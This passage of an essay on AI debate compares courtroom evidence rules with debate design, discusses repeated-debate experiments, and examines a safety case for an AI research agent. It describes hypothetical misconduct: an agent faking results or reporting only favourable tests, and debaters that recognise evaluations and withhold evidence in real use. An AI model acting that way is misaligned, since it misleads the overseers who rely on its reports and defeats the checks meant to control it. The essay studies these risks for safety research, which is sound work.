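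The law on silence is a clear example. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court barred prosecutors and judges from telling jurors that a defendant's refusal to testify suggests guilt. Jurors in American civil cases may draw a similar inference from silence, and a 1994 law sometimes allows English juries to do so in criminal cases. Silence is no less informative in an American criminal trial than in these other cases. The American criminal rule protects the defendant's right not to testify, which a debater does not have.

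Privilege can keep decisive evidence out of court. Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer, spoke to a private lawyer nine days before he killed himself in 1993, and investigators later wanted the lawyer's notes. In *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the notes remained confidential after Foster's death, because clients would otherwise be less frank with their lawyers. Designers of AI debate may also want some privacy for a debater's written reasoning, but their aim would be to keep training from teaching the debater to hide its thoughts.

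Courts limit disclosure partly because lawyers charge by the hour to read documents, and an AI debater can read them for far less money. Courts also limit how long after a judgment people can reopen a case. In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the Supreme Court refused a condemned man a federal hearing on new evidence of his innocence, partly because of the need for finality. A designer who discovers that a debate left something out can rerun the debate.

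A rule may therefore have survived because it saves money, settles disputes or protects the accused. Even rules meant to uncover the truth have had little testing, since courts seldom learn for certain whether a verdict was right.

### Running the same case again

Designers of AI debate can run the same case a hundred times with fresh judges, changing one rule each time or swapping the sides, which no court can do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used 100 pairs of true and false statements to produce 200 debates, with the arguments in both orders. Swapping the order reveals a bias that a single trial would hide. For example, if the honest debater wins 80% of the time when it speaks last and 60% when it speaks first, the judge favours the last speaker.

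Researchers can check whether a rule works by testing it on questions with known answers. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, the judge's approval rose, which would have looked like progress if they had lacked an answer key.

Designers can also give both debaters the same files, or withhold some from one debater to measure the effect. They can question a saved copy of a debater about what it left out. With model judges, a small experiment could compare two disclosure rules. If judges were right 74% of the time under one rule and 84% under the other, about 260 debates under each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

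Buhl and colleagues point out that success on such questions may not carry over to questions without known answers. Debaters may also recognise a test. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, a model considered in 96% of cases that it might be under evaluation. That does not show that the model behaved differently as a result. But a debater that did behave differently could disclose everything in tests and withhold evidence in real use, where the rule that performed better in the experiment might then make no difference.

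### Selective evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

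Their argument rests on four claims, and selective evidence threatens all of them.

| Claim in the safety case | How selective evidence threatens it |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | Both debaters may avoid counterarguments that they do not want people to hear |
| A system that plays well gives mostly correct answers | A correct answer can still mislead through what it omits |
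| Continued training keeps the error rate low during use | Training that corrects wrong answers may leave omissions alone |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Omissions that do not count as errors can add up over many papers |

Much of the difficulty comes from the sketch defining honesty as giving correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that a correct verdict need not constrain which true points a debater conveys. An agent that ran twelve tests and wrote a paper about only the six favourable ones could have an error rate of zero.

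Before anyone uses a paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims, and the paper must pass every time. Repetition protects against chance mistakes, but a paper that truthfully reports six tests could pass however often the checker asked whether it contained untrue claims.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that true but subtly misleading claims might go undetected. Their partial remedy is to hold debates about the agent's actions while it prepares the paper. This suits the twelve tests well, because an opponent can challenge the decision to leave out six results, and the records of all twelve are in the same data centre. The checker could also debate whether the paper omits any result in those records that would change its conclusion. Neither measure would reliably reveal an unfavourable study that the agent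 remembered from its training and never looked up.
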